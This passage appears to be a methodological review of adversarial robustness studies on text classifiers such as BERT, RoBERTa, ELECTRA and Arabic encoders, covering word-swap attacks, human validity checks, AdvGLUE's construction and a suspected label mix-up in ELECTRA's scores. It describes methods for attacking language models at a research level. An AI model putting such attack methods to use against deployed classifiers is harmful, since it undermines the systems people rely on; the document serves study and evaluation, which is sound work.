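In an invented example, models M and N each classify 100 texts correctly, and the attack has an unlimited query budget. At a similarity threshold of 0.9, which allows only close synonyms, the attack overturns 30 of M's predictions and 10 of N's, so N looks more robust. At a threshold of 0.5, which also allows looser synonyms, it overturns 40 of M's and 80 of N's, so M looks more robust. Both results are correct, and reporting accuracy at several thresholds would show both.

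Query budgets can have a similar effect. TextFooler uses about one query per word to rank the words before it tries any substitutes, so with a budget of 200 queries it would never alter a 215-word review, and every model would appear perfectly robust. With 400 queries, it might overturn a prediction that depends on one word but run out before overturning one that depends on six. Nguyen and Luu allowed 50 queries per word, or about 15,700 for their average film review. TextFooler needed far fewer on average against BERT in the earlier study, so this limit probably had little effect on their ranking of models.

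The choice of attack can also change which model appears more robust. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), the success rate against one BERT classifier was 25.4% with the A2T attack and 66.7% with TextFooler. A second BERT classifier, which had first been fine-tuned on another dataset, was less robust than the first under A2T (33.0%) but slightly more robust under TextFooler (64.1%). Both classifiers used the same pretrained network, so a difference in pretraining cannot explain the change in ranking.

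### Five models for Arabic text

Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, compared five bidirectional encoders with similar architectures but different pretraining texts. They fine-tuned each to judge the sentiment of Arabic tweets, then used six attacks:

- adding diacritics, the marks that indicate vowels in Arabic
- replacing letters with similar-looking ones
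- changing spellings to imitate another dialect
- replacing influential words with words that AraBERT's masked language model proposes
- replacing conjunctions with similar ones
- paraphrasing the whole text

The table shows accuracy in percent before and after each attack.

| Model | Pretraining text | Clean | Diacritics | Similar letters | Dialect spelling | AraBERT substitutes | Conjunctions | Paraphrase |
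|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | Mainly Modern Standard Arabic | 94 | 2 | 0 | 91 | 81 | 36 | 14 |
| MARBERT | Standard and dialectal Arabic, including tweets | 99 | 94 | 86 | 97 | 60 | 97.5 | 14 |
| CaMeLBERT | Classical, standard and dialectal Arabic | 95 | 15 | 17 | 64 | 70.7 | 73.5 | 22 |
| Multilingual BERT | 104 languages | 87 | 45 | 48 | 65 | 47.8 | 83 | 28 |
| XLM-T | Many languages, including tweets | 94 | 65 | 73 | 80 | 50 | 55 | 11 |

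MARBERT handled diacritics and similar letters far better than AraBERT, which Alajmi and colleagues attribute to MARBERT's varied and noisy pretraining data. XLM-T came second on both attacks and was also trained on many tweets, which supports this explanation. The results for dialect spellings fit it less well. AraBERT lost only 3 points although its training text was mainly standard Arabic, while CaMeLBERT, whose training data included dialects, lost 31.

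Tokenizers could explain some of these differences. A tokenizer that removes diacritics before splitting a text would almost completely protect a model from the first attack, which adds diacritics, whatever the model's pretraining data. The attacks also changed more text for some models than for others. Adding diacritics altered about 10% of multilingual BERT's texts and 33% of XLM-T's.

Differences in clean accuracy can affect which model ranks as more robust. With AraBERT's substitutes, XLM-T had slightly higher accuracy under attack than multilingual BERT, at 50% compared with 47.8%. But XLM-T had started from 94% and multilingual BERT from 87%, so the attack success rate, or the share of correct answers overturned, was also slightly higher against XLM-T, at about 47% compared with 45%. Both gaps are small enough to be noise.

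The paraphrase results need particular caution. All five models received the same paraphrases, and their accuracies ranged from 11% to 28% on a two-label task. If the paraphrases had only removed useful information, accuracy on balanced data should have moved towards 50%. Accuracies this far below chance suggest that the paraphrases often changed the sentiment, that the selected texts were unusually difficult, or that the altered texts led all five models to favour the less common label.

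### Is BERT-Attack harder on BERT?

BERT-Attack queries the model under attack throughout its search, so it adapts to RoBERTa or XLNet as well as to BERT. Any bias would come only from the substitute words it tries, which are words that a pretrained BERT predicts as plausible in the context. That bias could go in either direction. A fine-tuned BERT may share weaknesses with the pretrained BERT that generated the substitutes, which would make the attack more effective against it. But BERT may also have similar representations for words it predicts as interchangeable, which would make its output less likely to change when one replaces another.

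A fair test would use both BERT and RoBERTa as sources of substitutes and run both attacks against both models. If $S(v, g)$ is the success rate against model $v$ with substitutes from model $g$, the bias would be

$$S(\text{BERT}, \text{BERT}) + S(\text{RoBERTa}, \text{RoBERTa}) - S(\text{BERT}, \text{RoBERTa}) - S(\text{RoBERTa}, \text{BERT})$$

A positive value would mean that substitutes do more damage to the model that proposes them. This calculation cancels out any general difference in robustness between the two models and in quality between the two sets of substitutes. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

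Nguyen and Luu's results offer indirect evidence on whether BERT-Attack is especially effective against BERT. If it were, RoBERTa's lead over BERT should be larger under BERT-Attack than under TextFooler. On news topics, the lead was 5.5 points under BERT-Attack and 6.6 under TextFooler, which shows no sign of a bias, though a bias of a few points could go unnoticed with 1,000 texts. The results on business reviews are ambiguous. The lead was smaller under BERT-Attack (6.2 points, compared with 9.6 under TextFooler), but RoBERTa kept 3.2 times as many correct answers as BERT, compared with 1.9 times as many under TextFooler.

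The evidence from Arabic is contradictory. In tests by Alajmi and colleagues, the attack with AraBERT's substitutes reduced AraBERT's accuracy by only 13 points and every other model's by at least 24, but it also made the fewest changes to the texts used against AraBERT. They describe an earlier study in which a similar attack reduced AraBERT's accuracy by about 27%, but reduced the accuracy of a convolutional network and a recurrent network by only about 5%. AraBERT was the only pretrained transformer in that study, so its larger loss may be unrelated to the source of the substitutes.

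BERT-Attack's substitutes should resemble the replaced words in ELECTRA's pretraining, because a masked language model proposes both. If training on replaced words makes ELECTRA more robust, its lead over BERT should be larger under BERT-Attack than under TextFooler. Before attributing a larger lead to pretraining, researchers would need to check that BERT-Attack isn't simply harder on BERT.

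## Benchmarks checked by human readers

The attacks in the previous section relied on software to judge whether an altered text still had the same meaning. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge this instead, and estimated that 96% to 99% of successful word-swap attacks on BERT had changed the meaning.

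### How many word swaps keep the meaning

Hauser and colleagues attacked BERT-Base on 1,000 news items and 1,000 short business reviews, using TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE. The last two both take substitutes from BERT's masked language model, but BAE requires a closer match between the original and altered sentences. For each attack, crowd workers saw 100 word swaps as bare word pairs and another 100 with some of the surrounding text. The workers rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that each swap preserved the meaning, and a swap counted as valid if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree"). With the surrounding text shown, about 24% of TextFooler's swaps were valid, compared with 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE. BAE did worst despite its strict sentence check, which suggests that a high similarity score doesn't reliably show that two sentences mean the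 same thing.

Most attacks swap several words, and Hauser and colleagues counted an attack as valid only if every swap in it was. If $q$ is the share of valid swaps and $p(i)$ the share of successful attacks that change $i$ words, then

$$\Pr[\text{valid}] \approx \sum_i p(i)\, q^i$$

With $q = 0.24$, an attack is valid 24% of the time if it changes one word, 5.8% if it changes two and 1.4% if it changes three. Based on the numbers of words actually changed, the estimated share of valid attacks was about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE.

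These estimates may be too low, because the formula treats the swaps in a text as independent. If every attack changed three words and all the valid swaps fell in the same 24% of texts, 24% of attacks would be valid instead of 1.4%. Hauser and colleagues instead expect the estimates to be too high, since readers are probably less forgiving of a text with several changes. Their standard for a valid swap is also stricter than the definition of an adversarial perturbation requires. Replacing "terrible" with "boring" changes what a review says, but a reader would still call it negative.

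BERT looks far more robust under tighter limits on how much an attack can change the text. The TextFooler program that Hauser and colleagues used compared each new version of a text with the previous version, so the text could drift further from the original with each swap. When they compared each version with the original instead, at the same similarity threshold, the attack success rate fell from 85% to 25% on news and from 90% to 49% on reviews. Requiring closer synonyms and slightly more similar sentences reduced the rates to 7.5% on news and 11.1% on reviews.

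### What invalid examples do to a ranking

A model should change its answer when the meaning changes, but this counts as an error when attacks are not filtered. In Nguyen and Luu's test on news topics, TextFooler changed 66.5 of BERT's predictions per 100 texts and 60.5 of RoBERTa's. If 4% of these attacks were valid against both models, BERT would have 2.7 valid errors per 100 texts and RoBERTa 2.4, and the gap between them would shrink from 6.0 errors to less than one. If 4% were valid against BERT and 5% against RoBERTa, BERT would have fewer valid errors than RoBERTa, 2.7 compared with 3.0. Nobody seems to have measured the valid share separately for each model.

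The true number of valid weaknesses could be higher for both models, because an attack stops at its first success and may miss a valid change it would have found later. Still, a lead of a few points under unfiltered attacks is weak evidence that one model is more robust to valid changes than another.

Unfiltered attacks may partly measure how well a model handles rare words. In Hauser and colleagues' news data, the words that TextFooler removed appeared a median of 736 times in the fine-tuning set, and the words it inserted appeared a median of 18 times. BERT-Attack's insertions were much more common, with a median of 344. If RoBERTa's larger pretraining corpus helps it with rare words, its lead over BERT should be larger under TextFooler than under BERT-Attack. In Nguyen and Luu's tests, the lead was larger by about 1 point on news and 3 on business reviews, which slightly supports the pretraining-data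 explanation.

### The construction of AdvGLUE

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built a fixed test set called AdvGLUE and had people check much of it. It covers five GLUE tasks: sentiment (SST-2), duplicate questions (QQP), three-label inference (MNLI), two-label inference (RTE) and QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The altered texts come from 14 methods:

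- Five methods change words. They are TextBugger, used here for typos; TextFooler; BERT-Attack; SememePSO, which finds substitutes in a database of word meanings; and CompAttack, which combines several kinds of change and can inspect the model's internals.
- Five methods change sentences. Three rephrase them, and two add distractions such as "and true is true" or a random web address.
- Four sources supply examples that people wrote or built from templates, including inference questions written to fool a model.

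For the word changes and rephrasings, Wang and colleagues filtered the results in four steps:

1. They attacked three surrogate models: BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models.
2. They kept an example made against one surrogate only if it also fooled the other two.
3. They discarded word-level examples that changed more than 15% of the words, and kept the rephrasings most similar to the originals.
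4. Five trained annotators labelled each remaining example. It stayed in the benchmark if at least four agreed and their answer matched the original label.

About 90% of the word-level examples for SST-2 and 95% of those for QQP failed either the automatic filters or the annotators' review, with the other tasks in between. The paper's abstract attributes such failures to changed meanings and misled annotators, but its appendix shows that the automatic filters removed most of the examples. Out of every 100 word-level examples for SST-2, about 62 failed to fool all three surrogates and 16 changed too much of the text. The annotators rejected 12 of the remaining 22, 8 because too few annotators agreed and 4 because they agreed on a different label.

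Across the five tasks, annotators rejected between 53% and 71% of the word-level examples they saw. This range is a better estimate than the 90% figure of how often attacks produce invalid texts. It is also well below the 96% to 99% from Hauser and colleagues, probably because AdvGLUE's annotators judged only the label and saw texts with few changed words. Annotators rejected typos least often. On SST-2, they rejected 22% of the TextBugger examples they saw, compared with 52% for BERT-Attack and 63% for TextFooler.

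Wang and colleagues also report human accuracy of 85% to 92% on the finished examples. They compared one randomly chosen annotator with the majority, but at least four out of five annotators had already agreed on every example. A random annotator would therefore match the majority at least about 80% of the time, so the reported accuracy is weak evidence of how easy the texts are for a new reader.

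The distractions and the human-written examples, which make up 1,760 of the 4,978 test items (35%), did not go through this filtering. Some of them are not perturbations. The review "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying" has no original text to compare it with and tests whether a model understands the order of events. Even the filtered examples can be clumsy. One replaces "influenced" with "infected" in a question about which strangers have "infected your life the most".

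### Scores of six large models

The table gives the scores in percent. MNLI has two scores, one for texts from the same genres as the training data and one for texts from other genres. QQP has accuracy and F1, which accounts for both missed duplicates and pairs wrongly labelled as duplicates.

| Model | GLUE average | AdvGLUE average | SST-2 | QNLI | QQP | MNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
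| BERT-Large | 85.76 | 33.68 | 33.03 | 39.77 | 37.91 / 16.56 | 28.72 / 27.05 | 40.46 |
| ELECTRA-Large | 93.16 | 41.69 | 58.59 | 57.54 | 61.37 / 42.40 | 14.62 / 20.22 | 23.03 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 91.44 | 50.21 | 58.52 | 52.48 | 57.11 / 41.80 | 50.78 / 39.62 | 45.39 |
| T5-Large | 90.39 | 56.82 | 60.56 | 57.64 | 63.03 / 55.68 | 48.43 / 38.98 | 62.83 |
| ALBERT-XXLarge | 91.87 | 59.22 | 66.83 | 63.84 | 56.40 / 32.35 | 51.83 / 44.17 | 73.03 |
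| DeBERTa-Large | 92.67 | 60.86 | 57.89 | 57.85 | 60.43 / 47.98 | 58.36 / 52.46 | 78.95 |

All six models did badly by this measure. On QQP, always answering "not equivalent" would give an accuracy of 70.4%, higher than any of theirs. A model's GLUE and AdvGLUE averages come from different texts, so the difference between them is not an attack success rate.

The amount of pretraining data can't easily explain DeBERTa's lead of more than 10 points over RoBERTa, since DeBERTa had only about half as much, according to *DeBERTa* (2020). Both models use masked language modelling, so the objective is not an obvious cause either. DeBERTa's separate vectors for content and position could have helped, and so could its fine-tuning. ALBERT-XXLarge also beat RoBERTa by 9 points with about two-thirds as many parameters, although its pretraining used a lot of computation.

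### ELECTRA task by task

ELECTRA had the highest average on GLUE and the second-lowest on AdvGLUE. If this result is sound, it is strong evidence against the claim that replaced-token detection makes a model robust. But ELECTRA's deficit relative to RoBERTa comes entirely from MNLI and RTE, where it trailed by 28 and 22 points and scored far below chance. It tied with RoBERTa on SST-2 and scored 5 points higher on QNLI and slightly higher on QQP. It averaged 56.0 across these three tasks, compared with 53.5 for RoBERTa and 56.6 for DeBERTa.

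A failed fine-tuning run would not explain these scores. A model that has learned nothing guesses or always gives the same answer. On AdvGLUE's RTE, always answering "entailment" scores 40.5% and always answering "not entailment" scores 59.5%. On MNLI, every constant answer scores at least 30%. ELECTRA also scored about 90% on the clean versions of both tasks, so it had evidently learned them, unless those clean scores come from a different run.

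Scores below chance can be genuine, because AdvGLUE selects examples that fool its surrogates, and a model that closely resembles a surrogate will get most of them wrong. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested BERT-Base on AdvGLUE's public development set. Averaged over five runs, its accuracy was 19.3% on the MNLI texts from other genres and 37.0% on RTE. But BERT was one of the surrogates. For this selection to explain ELECTRA's scores too, examples chosen to fool RoBERTa would have to fool ELECTRA much more often than they fool a freshly fine-tuned RoBERTa, and only on two of the five tasks.

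Swapped labels would explain the numbers better. ELECTRA got 70 of the 304 RTE items right. If the two labels were swapped, its real score would be 234, or 77.0%, between ALBERT's and DeBERTa's.

The effect of mismatched label numbers is less obvious with three labels. Hugging Face's *Adversarial GLUE* page numbers the MNLI labels 0 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 2 for contradiction, while a copy of some TensorFlow code on Code Climate orders them contradiction, entailment, neutral. If a model uses the TensorFlow order and the scoring program uses AdvGLUE's, "contradiction" becomes "entailment", "entailment" becomes "neutral" and "neutral" becomes "contradiction". Every right answer then counts as wrong, and some wrong answers count as right. A model that is 60% accurate and divides its errors evenly between the two wrong labels would score 20%, close to ELECTRA's 14.62 and 20.22.

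Hugging Face's *textattack bert base MNLI fixed* page describes such a mix-up in a BERT classifier, whose accuracy on MNLI was 7% before someone corrected the label order and 84.44% afterwards. Half of the corrected classifier's 15.56% error rate is 7.8%, close to the original 7% accuracy, so the same arithmetic works there. In *Got random accuracy*, a forum user named chord reported yet another label order in a RoBERTa classifier.

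ELECTRA's scores on MNLI also suggest that labels were shifted. Every model did badly on two parts of the benchmark. ELECTRA scored 26.3% on 194 questions about numbers, compared with RoBERTa's 28.4%, and 26.9% on 193 questions that people had written to fool a model, compared with RoBERTa's 16.6%. On the other 1,477 items, the published figures imply that ELECTRA was right between 11% and 19% of the time and RoBERTa between 44% and 58%. ELECTRA was therefore average or better on the parts where other models did badly, but far behind them on the rest. Shifted labels would produce this pattern, since they turn right answers into wrong ones and some wrong answers into right ones.

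There is no direct proof of a fault. GLUE uses the same two label names for QNLI as for RTE, yet ELECTRA's QNLI score looks normal, so the mistake would have to be in task-specific code or files. It would also have to leave the clean scores unaffected. This could happen if the clean scores came from different code, and Wang and colleagues do list only one clean MNLI score for ELECTRA but two for most models. The only other model with one clean MNLI score, a RoBERTa with adversarial training, also had a surprisingly low AdvGLUE score on MNLI.

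Correcting the RTE score alone would raise ELECTRA's AdvGLUE average from 41.7 to 52.5, above RoBERTa's. If its MNLI score also matched RoBERTa's, the average would be 58.0. Until someone repeats the test, ELECTRA's average should not count as evidence for or against replaced-token detection.

No correction or replication seems to have appeared. In October 2025 the official AdvGLUE leaderboard still listed ELECTRA's score as 0.4169. But the maintainers released the labeled test set in January 2024, so a researcher could fine-tune ELECTRA-Large on RTE and MNLI and count how often it confuses each pair of labels.

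### Word-level attacks and the replaced-token explanation

AdvGLUE's word-level results are the most direct evidence of whether pretraining on replaced words protects ELECTRA. The table gives percent accuracy for each kind of attack, averaged over the five tasks.

| Model | Typos (TextBugger) | Synonyms (TextFooler) | BERT's suggestions (BERT-Attack) | Database substitutes (SememePSO) | Combined (CompAttack) |
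|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 31.96 | 42.02 | 45.18 | 45.86 | 33.85 |
| ELECTRA-Large | 45.12 | 43.07 | 47.95 | 46.33 | 47.33 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 57.19 | 56.54 | 60.47 | 49.81 | 55.92 |
| T5-Large | 67.94 | 60.04 | 64.60 | 59.84 | 58.50 |
| ALBERT-XXLarge | 67.61 | 66.71 | 73.49 | 70.36 | 59.52 |
| DeBERTa-Large | 74.87 | 65.07 | 68.02 | 65.30 | 62.54 |

In the table, ELECTRA leads BERT by 13 points on typos but by only 0.5 to 3 points on the three kinds of word swap. If replaced-token detection helps in the way its supporters suggest, the lead should be larger on word swaps. ELECTRA also trails RoBERTa in every column.

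But MNLI and RTE make up two-fifths of each average, so the suspect scores affect every column. If the RTE labels were swapped, a true accuracy of 80% on one kind of attack would appear as 20%, and 60% on another would appear as 40%, so the attack that ELECTRA handled better would look worse. Correcting the columns would require separate results for each task and attack. ELECTRA is also the only one of the six models pretrained with replaced-token detection. *DeBERTaV3* (2021) introduced a later DeBERTa that uses this objective, but the DeBERTa in AdvGLUE is the original version, which was pretrained with masked language modeling.

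The comparison of BERT with RoBERTa does not depend on ELECTRA's scores. RoBERTa led by 14.5 points under TextFooler and 15.3 under BERT-Attack, so the AdvGLUE results do not add to the weak evidence in Nguyen and Luu's results that RoBERTa gains more when the inserted words are rare. RoBERTa led by 25 points on typos, which counts against the prediction that its tokenizer makes it worse than BERT at typos in common words, although the way AdvGLUE's examples were chosen complicates any comparison with BERT.

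### Choosing examples that fool BERT and RoBERTa

A model's score on the filtered part of AdvGLUE estimates a conditional probability:

$$\text{Score}(v) = \Pr[\,v \text{ is right about } x' \mid \text{all surrogates are wrong about } x'\,]$$

where $x'$ is an altered text. The more a model's errors coincide with those of the surrogates, the lower its score, even if it makes no more errors overall.

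In an invented example, models R and D each misclassify 400 of 1,000 altered texts, so they are equally robust. A researcher builds a benchmark from the 400 texts that R misclassifies. R scores 0% on it. If D's errors are unrelated to R's, D misclassifies 40% of these texts and scores 60%. A second copy of R, fine-tuned with a new random seed, might share 300 of the original's 400 errors and would then score 25%.

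BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large are like the second copy, because Wang and colleagues fine-tuned them with different seeds from the surrogates. The attacks may also work on closely related models. ELECTRA has the same vocabulary as uncased BERT, so if that was the surrogate, a typo that breaks a word into pieces BERT handles poorly gives ELECTRA the same pieces. T5 differs more from both surrogates in architecture and training, which may have helped its score.

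Wang and colleagues acknowledge the concern that such a benchmark favors models whose errors differ from those of the surrogates. They reply that their filtered examples expose weaknesses that many models share, and cite ELECTRA, which scored below RoBERTa overall although it was not a surrogate. This evidence depends on ELECTRA's scores on MNLI and RTE, which look abnormal. On the other three tasks, ELECTRA did as well as RoBERTa or better, as one would expect if the selection of examples put RoBERTa at a disadvantage.

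The unfiltered examples, which did not have to fool the surrogates, allow a rough check on the size of this effect. RoBERTa trailed DeBERTa by an average of 10.5 points on the filtered examples (the five word-level attacks and the rephrasings) and 12.4 points on the unfiltered ones (the distractions and the four human-written sources). If selection explained most of DeBERTa's lead, the lead should have been smaller on the unfiltered examples. However, these examples also test different skills, such as arithmetic, and the writers of one source had tried to fool BERT and RoBERTa. A cleaner test would be to rebuild the filtered part with DeBERTa and ALBERT as surrogates and see how much the ranking changes.

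### Later uses of AdvGLUE

Researchers have learned little about newer encoders from AdvGLUE. In October 2025 its leaderboard had only 12 entries, the latest from July 2022 with a score of 0.6545. Some later work uses the benchmark to test changes to a single model. *IM-BERT* (2025), for example, reported that computing the layers differently gave an average gain of 5.4 points over its own BERT baseline. Such gains show that a model can improve without a new pretraining objective, but these studies don't compare objectives.

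Recent uses mostly involve large language models. *aiXamine* (2025) includes 576 AdvGLUE items as prompts in a suite of safety tests. According to the survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), AdvGLUE's successor, AdvGLUE++, covers models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA, which the original left out. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) used AdvGLUE++ to study language models with compressed weight matrices, and measured robustness by the drop in accuracy from clean to altered inputs.

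The encoders from *ModernELECTRA* (2026) could provide a new test of ELECTRA's objective. *ModernELECTRA* pretrained compact models with replaced-token detection and a text-reconstruction task, then evaluated them on GLUE, sentence-embedding tasks and transfer between languages. Its 31-million-parameter model scored 86.0 on GLUE, compared with 83.5 for a similarly sized encoder from the Ettin family under the same fine-tuning protocol. Running both on AdvGLUE's released test set would at least show whether ELECTRA's collapse on MNLI and RTE recurs in a model with a similar objective.

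## Observational studies of fine-tuned models

Researchers usually attack models they have fine-tuned themselves. Many classifiers in use come instead from Hugging Face, a website where developers upload models for others to download and fine-tune again for their own tasks. Attacking these models without changing them shows roughly how robust real classifiers are. But their developers chose the data, labels and settings independently, which adds further confounds.

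### Twenty classifiers from Hugging Face

A 2024 study by Qin and colleagues suggests that replaced-token detection may protect ELECTRA. They started with 45,688 text classifiers on the site and had ChatGPT read each model's description and name the model its developer had fine-tuned. ChatGPT was correct for 97 of the 100 models they checked by hand. They call the starting model "upstream" and the further fine-tuned one "downstream". They kept only pairs whose developers had declared all their training data and whose models each had at least 30 downloads in a month. Ten pairs met both conditions. These pairs contain 18 models, because one upstream model appears in three of them, and the researchers added two popular classifiers to make a sample of 20.

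The table lists the pairs, with tasks inferred from the models' names. The last column gives the change in attack success rate, in percentage points, from the upstream to the downstream model.

| Pair | Upstream model | Downstream model | Label in the study | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hate speech in tweets (DistilRoBERTa) | Harassment in Spanish tweets | BERT | Over +30 |
| 2 | Sentiment of reviews | Sentiment of reviews | BERT | Rise |
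| 3 | Financial sentiment (FinBERT) | US central bank statements | BERT | Rise |
| 4 | Financial sentiment (FinBERT) | Cryptocurrency text | BERT | Rise |
| 5 | Financial sentiment (FinBERT) | Environmental, social and governance topics | BERT | Over +35 |
| 6 | Chinese sentiment (RoBERTa) | Chinese sentiment | BERT | Rise |
| 7 | Sentiment of financial news (DistilRoBERTa) | Not clear from the name | BERT | Rise |
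| 8 | Japanese sentiment | Japanese sentiment | BERT | Rise |
| 9 | Suicidality | Suicidality | ELECTRA | Fall |
| 10 | Malay-English text (ELECTRA-Small) | Malay-English text | ELECTRA | Fall |

Qin and colleagues ran six attacks on every model. Besides TextFooler, PWWS and TextBugger, they used HotFlip (which mainly alters letters), SCPN (which rephrases sentences) and a generative adversarial network (which learns to produce texts close to the original). They took 100 texts from the training set of each of four English sentiment datasets: SST-2, IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Amazon reviews. Six attacks on four datasets give 24 tests per model.

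They define success rate unusually, as the share of all adversarial samples that the model gets wrong. This includes texts it would have got wrong anyway, and they don't report the clean accuracies needed to correct for this. By this measure, the average attack success rate against each model ranged from 30% to 78%, with a mean of 52.7%. TextFooler and PWWS were the most effective attacks.

For each pair, the researchers averaged the success rate $S$ over the 24 tests and took the difference

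$$\delta = S_{\text{down}} - S_{\text{up}}$$

A positive $\delta$ means the downstream model is easier to attack. It was positive in all eight pairs labelled BERT, averaging 16.84 points, and negative in both pairs labelled ELECTRA. The study's abstract gives an average rise of 12.60 points. If that figure covers all ten pairs, the success rate fell by an average of about 4.4 points in the ELECTRA pairs.

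Qin and colleagues say that replaced-token detection "may" explain the falls, but they are much firmer in recommending fine-tuning as the best way to reuse ELECTRA models where attacks are a concern.

### Problems with the ELECTRA inference

The biggest problem is that a change after fine-tuning is not a level of robustness. Both models in an ELECTRA pair have replaced-token detection in their history, so any protection that it gives should benefit both. Suppose that pretraining contributes an amount $a$ to the success rate, and that everything else contributes $u$ to the upstream model's rate and $d$ to the downstream model's. Then

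$$\delta = (a + d) - (a + u) = d - u$$

The contribution of pretraining cancels out of $\delta$. If replaced-token detection lowered the attack success rate against every ELECTRA classifier by 20 points, $\delta$ would be the same as if it had no effect. Replaced-token detection could influence $\delta$ only by changing how a second round of fine-tuning affects robustness, and its resemblance to a synonym attack gives no particular reason to expect that. A fall in the success rate also doesn't make a model robust. An ELECTRA classifier whose rate falls from 70% to 65% is still easier to attack than a BERT classifier whose rate rises from 35% to 50%.

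The levels wouldn't be easy to interpret either, because few of these models can do the task they were tested on. A suicidality classifier, for example, has no sentiment labels. It would presumably label nearly every film review "not suicidal", and the study does not explain how it converts that label into a sentiment. If "not suicidal" counts as "positive", the classifier is wrong about nearly every negative review, and the attack success rate on balanced data is about 50% before anyone has altered a word. If an attack succeeds only when it changes the prediction, the rate could be close to zero. Neither number measures how well the model resists attacks on suicidality detection.

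This mismatch also affects the rises in the BERT pairs. The two largest came from pair 1, which went from English hate speech to Spanish harassment, and pair 5, which went from financial sentiment to environmental, social and governance topics. FinBERT can at least classify the sentiment of a film review, but a classifier of governance topics can't. These two pairs account for almost half of the total rise, and the other six average less than 12 points.

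There are only two ELECTRA pairs, but the split between the groups is unlikely to be pure coincidence. If two falls landed at random among ten pairs, both would land on the ELECTRA pairs one time in 45. However, Qin and colleagues noticed the grouping only after they had the results, and three of the BERT pairs share FinBERT. Judging by their names, the ELECTRA pairs are also the only ones in which both models perform the same task and that task isn't sentiment analysis. More training on an unrelated task could easily raise or lower a sentiment score by chance, and two such pairs would both fall one time in four. Falls of about 4 points would be small enough for this, because each model's average is based on 400 texts and the standard error of a difference between two models could therefore be as high as 3.5 points.

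The study attributes the pattern to "architecture", but ELECTRA differs from BERT mainly in its pretraining objective and, in the released versions, its training data. The BERT label also covers several kinds of model, with three of the eight pairs starting from RoBERTa or DistilRoBERTa, a smaller model trained to imitate RoBERTa. The models also range in size from about 14 million parameters in ELECTRA-Small to 330 million in the Chinese RoBERTa.

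The average over all 24 tests also does not show whether the ELECTRA pairs improved more under TextFooler and PWWS, which substitute synonyms, than under the attacks that alter letters. Even a clear improvement under the synonym attacks would not show that learning to detect replacements makes a classifier less sensitive to them, because testing that requires matched pretraining runs.

In a result that does not depend on ELECTRA, the study found that 78.57% of the texts on which an attack had broken the upstream model were also vulnerable in the downstream model, compared with 58.24% of ordinary texts (the paper's introduction gives 71.3% instead of 78.57%). Weaknesses therefore seem to survive further fine-tuning. But some texts are probably easy to attack in any model, so researchers would need to test the same texts on an unrelated model to measure how much of the overlap is inherited.

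### Extra fine-tuning in BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2

Further fine-tuning also tends to increase vulnerability when researchers control the tasks. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* used three balanced two-label datasets on hate speech, political bias and gender bias. In the direct condition, a model trained on 600 texts from the target dataset. In the transfer condition, it first trained for one epoch on 12,000 texts from one of the other datasets, then on the 600. The researchers attacked each classifier with TextFooler and with A2T, which uses the model's gradients to choose which words to replace, and measured attack success rate in the usual way.

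Six pairings of a first dataset with a different target, each under two attacks, give 12 comparisons per model. The table averages the published success rates over datasets and attacks.

| Model | Parameters | Direct | Transfer | Comparisons in which the rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 110M | 46.5% | 53.0% | 11 of 12 |
| BERT-Large | 340M | 49.2% | 50.8% | 9 of 12 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 125M | 41.5% | 49.0% | 12 of 12 |
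| RoBERTa-Large | 355M | 40.6% | 44.7% | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-2 | 117M | 43.9% | 48.8% | 10 of 12 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 345M | 40.5% | 45.3% | 11 of 12 |
| GPT-2 Large | 762M | 44.2% | 44.8% | 6 of 12 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 49.5% | 52.1% | 9 of 12 |
| Gemma | 2B | 55.9% | 56.6% | 7 of 12 |
| Phi-2 | 2.7B | 50.0% | 48.8% | 5 of 12 |

The extra dataset made BERT-Base and RoBERTa-Base noticeably easier to attack, but affected their larger versions less. The paper concludes that larger models resist this effect better. The trend is uneven within GPT-2, where the Medium model's rate rose as much as the smallest one's, and XL did worse than Large. The experimenters used LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small added matrices, only for the three largest models (GPT-2 XL, Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi-2), so size and training method changed together.

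A model with a smaller rise can still be easier to attack overall. In the direct condition, BERT-Large had a higher success rate than BERT-Base, and Gemma had the highest of all. The paper's text says that the starting rate fell with size in BERT, but its table contradicts this. The paper reports changes as relative percentages, so the 82% increase for the smallest GPT-2, for example, is a rise from 16.4% to 29.8%, or about 13 percentage points.

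It's also hard to say why the extra dataset did harm. The transferred models trained on 21 times as many texts as the others, and no model got that much training on the target dataset alone. A model trained on 12,600 texts about gender bias might have become just as vulnerable. The experimenters tried to keep the final training loss similar in both conditions, but this only partly addresses the worry.

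These results make the falls in the ELECTRA pairs look less remarkable. Attack success rates also fell in 3 of the 12 comparisons for BERT-Large, 4 for RoBERTa-Large, 6 for GPT-2 Large and 7 for Phi-2, none of which was pretrained with replaced-token detection. Some of these falls were large. For example, TextFooler's success rate against RoBERTa-Large on gender bias fell from 73.8% to 61.3% when the model was trained on political bias first.

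An attack's success rate can fall while the classifier gets worse. In another experiment, the same team trained BERT on hate speech, then on political bias, then on gender bias. After the final task, A2T's success rate on hate speech had dropped from 30.6% to 21.6%. But clean accuracy had also dropped, from 78.1% to 69.9%, and accuracy under attack had barely changed, from 54.3% to 55.0%. Most of the correct answers BERT lost were ones the attack could already overturn.

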